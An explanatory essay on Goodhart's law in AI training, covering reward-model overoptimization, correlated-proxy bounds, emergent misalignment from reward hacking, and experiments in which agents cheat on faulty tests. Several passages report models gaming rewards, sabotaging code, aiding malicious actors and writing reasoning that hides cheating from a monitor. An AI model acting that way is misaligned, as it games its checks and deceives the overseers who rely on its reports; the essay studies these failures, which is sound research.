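When an AI system is trained, m is a reward or a benchmark score, and q is anything else people want from the system, such as honesty or careful work on tasks nobody grades. A teacher who wants a bonus can try a few ways to raise scores. Training makes a long series of small changes to a network, each because it raises a reward, so it searches far more thoroughly for ways to increase m. If a positive response rate tends to weaken under pressure, training is a good place to look for that weakening.

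### The prediction that proxies come apart

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. He argues that trial and error works well for quickly measured goals, and machine learning can test many more strategies. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice offers no quick result to learn from. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well.

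In Christiano's scenario, the proxies work for a while, people repair them when they fail, and society gets richer. He doesn't claim that these pairs are rivals from the start. A police force that has to reduce complaints can begin by preventing crime, but eventually it creates a false sense of security, hides its failures and suppresses complaints. The response rate starts out positive and turns negative, perhaps without a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

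Suppressing a complaint improves the record without making anyone safer, so part of the problem is how the police measure m, as with cheating on an exam. Suppression lowers q through its side effects, by taking effort away from policing and removing the information people need to notice the failure. The essay is a forecast and doesn't specify how much optimization it takes to reach the turning point.

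Manheim and Garrabrant describe mechanisms that could produce one. They call a failure *extremal* when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because people fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases. Suppose curiosity depends on skill as follows:

q = 5 + 0.6(m − 5) − 0.06(m − 5)².

As skill rises from 5 to 7, curiosity rises by almost one unit. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 9.8 units of curiosity at a skill of 15, but the true figure is 5. At that point, each further unit of skill lowers curiosity by 0.6 units. The relationship can also change abruptly at a boundary, as it did when the school's timetable filled up.

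*Causal* failures happen when the optimizer's intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning without affecting what the pupils learn. In another example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Pupils may then do better on two tests, but their scores on one predict their scores on the other less well.

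Some of these mechanisms need not cause harm. Changing grades gives a response rate of zero, and training a skill that both tests need can raise both scores. A loss also requires some rivalry, such as when changing the grades takes up teaching time.

### Rise and fall in controlled experiments

Researchers can trace the whole curve if they have access to the true objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use it because asking people about every answer would be too slow. Gao and colleagues used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human raters, trained reward models to imitate it, and then optimized language models against those reward models. The gold-standard score rose and then fell. This curve was less pronounced for larger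 reward models and for those trained on more data, according to a summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

When the optimizer simply picked the best of many answers, the change in the true score fitted the formula

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would write. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at α/β. Near the start, the slope is almost exactly α, so early results reveal little about β, which determines where the peak is. The reward model in these experiments is an imperfect estimate of the whole true score and doesn't leave out any particular quality, so the fall can't be traced to one neglected good.

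Karwowski and colleagues studied small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, where they could calculate everything. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions, then gradually increased the optimization pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on which worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for commercial AI training, but it does show that a drop isn't rare, though it doesn't always happen.

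Their explanation is geometric. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, with fixed weights. The feasible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer first moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it hits a face, it has to turn and slide along it, and any such turn may take it away from what the true reward favours. The earlier example of outcomes that fill a circle works in much the same way. Since true value is linear in the frequencies, all of the drops come from the shape of the feasible set rather than from diminishing returns.

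Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires a limit on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Suppose this angle is at most 30° and the optimizer is moving along a face at 70° to the proxy's direction. Each unit of distance now adds cos 70°, or 0.34, to the proxy, compared with 1 before the optimizer hit the face. If the true reward points away from the face, at 100° to the path, true value falls by 0.17 per unit of distance. If it points more towards the face, at 40° to the path, true value rises by 0.77. The rule stops the optimizer once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin 30°, or 0.5, because at least one possible true reward would then fall.

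In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. The example shows why, since the rule gives up a possible gain of 0.77 to avoid a possible loss of 0.17. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit on the angle is too small.

### How far a correlation can be trusted

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's 2025 paper *Correlated Proxies* defines precisely what it means for a proxy to be good under ordinary conditions. It represents those conditions with a reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is correlated if its reward has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than under the reference policy.

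A proxy can correlate positively with true value even if the unmeasured quality falls as the proxy rises. If true value is m + q and the proxy is m, the two are positively correlated whenever the slope of q on m is above −1. For example, persuasiveness would still correlate with overall value if more persuasive answers were somewhat less accurate.

The correlation does limit the damage as long as the new policy stays close to the old one. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, let g be the gain in the proxy, and let D be the distance between the two policies (the square root of their chi-squared divergence). Then

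true gain ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · D) / r.

This follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy at distance D can raise the remainder's average by at most D times that standard deviation. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

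Suppose r is 0.8. A policy at distance 2 that raises the proxy by 1.5 must raise the true reward by at least 0.38. With the same correlation, the formula allows a loss of up to 1.25 for a policy at distance 5 that raises the proxy by 2. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore recommend penalizing this distance during training. Their penalty compares how often the trained and reference policies end up in each situation and what they do there, whereas the usual penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions.

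Another way to study the limit is to look only at the options with the highest proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a regime in which the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among these options and the expected goal falls as selection gets stricter. The two changes are closely related because, if the highest-scoring options have less of the goal than those just below them, a stricter threshold discards the better ones.

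In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/T^(b−1), where T is the threshold and a larger b means that very large discrepancies are rarer. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. So the goal falls faster when large discrepancies are rarer, because of how the example ties their size to low values of the goal. If the goal is m + q and the proxy is m, then under strict selection q falls by slightly more than one unit for each unit m rises. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing both how often large discrepancies occur and whether they occur where the goal is low.

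*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the gap between the proxy and the true goal can grow along any of them. Nobody can write down the true goal, so the point where more optimization becomes harmful can't be calculated in advance. The paper concludes that developers need to limit optimization, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

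The argument better supports the claim that we can't know the breaking point in advance than any claim about which way the proxy and the goal will diverge. It rests on theorems about particular families of distributions, and Armstrong's mirrored goal shows that the gap can open in either direction. Even so, a developer who regularly has experts examine a sample of a model's work may see q start to fall, provided that the decline is gradual and the model doesn't hide it.

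### Generalization as a production link

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the goods compete for resources. In a neural network, the goods are also connected because the same weights produce behaviour on every task. A change that raises the reward on one task can therefore alter behaviour on others.

For a small training step, the response rate has a simple formula. Let ∇m be the list of numbers showing how much m would change with each weight, and let ∇q be the corresponding list for q. A step that raises m as fast as possible moves the weights in proportion to ∇m, so

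dq/dm = (∇m · ∇q) / (∇m · ∇m).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With only two weights, if ∇m is (2, 1) and ∇q is (1, −1), the response rate is 1/5. If further training changes ∇m to (1, 2) while ∇q stays the same, the rate becomes −1/5. The sign changes because the easiest way to raise m now depends mostly on the second weight, and increasing that weight lowers q, not because any resource has run out.

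Training on a proxy can improve some unmeasured qualities and harm others in the same run. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers. Nearly all the material was in English, but the model also got better at following instructions in other languages. Its scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation fell. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the trade-off came from the training method rather than a fixed limit on what the network could do.

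Effort is still a reason to expect rivalry. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward can treat very different behaviours as equal. If a checker scores only the final answer to a maths problem, a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning earn the same score. Careful reasoning survives only if it produces correct answers with less effort than the shortcuts do. It may well do so on hard problems that have no shortcut. In the same way, the school where curious pupils learned faster kept some curiosity even though it cared only about scores.

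Bad habits can spread the same way good ones do. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew such cheating would work. The model learned to earn the reward without solving the problems. It also began to misbehave in ways the training never rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious actors.

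Safety training on ordinary chat-style requests restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who relied only on the chat tests would have concluded that q had recovered. More varied safety training worked better.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried another remedy: they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other kinds of misconduct. Two training runs can therefore teach the same way of raising m and have very different effects on q, depending on how the training presents the behaviour. Competition for resources can't easily explain this, because the instruction leaves the tasks and the reward unchanged.

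The result also suggests how training on a proxy could improve unmeasured qualities. If cheating on code can make a model less trustworthy elsewhere, rewarding honest work on tasks that are hard to cheat on might make it more trustworthy. But honest habits may carry over to other tasks less than cheating does. To find out, developers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without loopholes, and test both on conduct that neither reward covers. They would also need to test a copy with no further training, because the model trained without loopholes could behave better than the cheating one without having improved.

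Adding the neglected quality to the reward can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, strong optimization produced models that kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. The reward now measured how honest the reasoning looked, which improved while the reasoning became less useful as evidence of cheating.

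### Cheating that carries over to new tasks

Vaid's experiments show that conduct can spread from one task to another without training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test, but they could submit honest code or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% of those running one OpenAI model cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents who saw that the checker had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated.

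The agents then received a new problem with an empty record.

| What happened on the first problem | Who worked on the second | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw an accepted cheat | Same agent, same conversation | 70% |
| Agent saw an accepted cheat | New agent with the first one's notes | 39% |
| Agent saw an empty record | Comparison group | 32% |

The models' weights never changed, so the carry-over came from the conversation text, and it mostly disappeared when a new agent started with only a set of notes. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a different process, in which training changed the model itself. Carry-over also didn't always occur. In networks of 256 agents where no submission was labeled "accepted", cheating on the first problem spread to 30% of agents when nobody posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

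Vaid made honest work and a full score incompatible by including a faulty test, so these experiments measure how agents choose between the two. They don't measure how honesty responds to ordinary improvements in programming. On a problem with sound tests, an agent could raise its score by writing better code, and nothing in these results suggests that doing so would make it less honest.

The reward is also not the only cause of the cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, copying a method that had just failed to raise m. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label in the record acts as permission and the code itself supplies a working method.

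Good conduct varied as much as bad conduct did. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter reported the problem.

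### Two models with the same benchmark score

Usefulness may also fail to keep up with benchmark scores, because developers can train towards tasks that are easy to grade, while much of what employers want is hard to grade. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and also tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November 2026 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

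The gap shows that the index doesn't determine the quality of this kind of work. If training always produced index scores and quality in fixed proportions, like beef and hides, models with equal index scores would do equally well on Epoch's tasks. Evidently developers can reach the same index score with different levels of quality, much as sheep breeders could vary the proportions of wool and meat.

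A 17-point gap in hand-graded quality between two models with nearly the same index score doesn't show how quality responds when the index rises. A response rate compares the change in quality with the change in the index, m, which is roughly zero here. Suppose each extra point on the index brings two extra points of quality for both companies, but one company started from a higher level. The models would still be 17 points apart at any shared index score, and both response rates would be positive. The same gap could also arise if one company's training improved the work and the other's made it worse.

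Comparing each model with its predecessor comes closer to showing how unmeasured qualities respond to training on a proxy. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders then were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained about 17 points in one update and OpenAI's gained almost nothing, while both moved up the index. The response would then be clearly positive for Anthropic and near zero for OpenAI. However, with only a dozen or so tasks, chance could have affected the results considerably, and a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides the pressure to do well on benchmarks.

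Two models that tie on a combined index can also differ in the skills it measures. In Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the math part of the index, a record at the time, and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If Epoch's tasks depend more on one measured skill than another, two models with the same total will perform differently on them even if no unmeasured quality is involved.

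Which model ranks first also depends on the choice of tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this benchmark despite weak results in software engineering. So Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch's tasks doesn't extend to professional work in general.

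A better estimate would come from a single model, saved at several points while a developer trains it on a fixed set of graded tasks. Experts would grade each version's work on the same set of unseen tasks, without knowing which version produced it. The slope between neighbouring points would estimate the response rate at that level of optimization, and successive slopes would show whether the rate was shrinking. Outsiders can rarely run this test because companies release finished models and keep the intermediate versions private.
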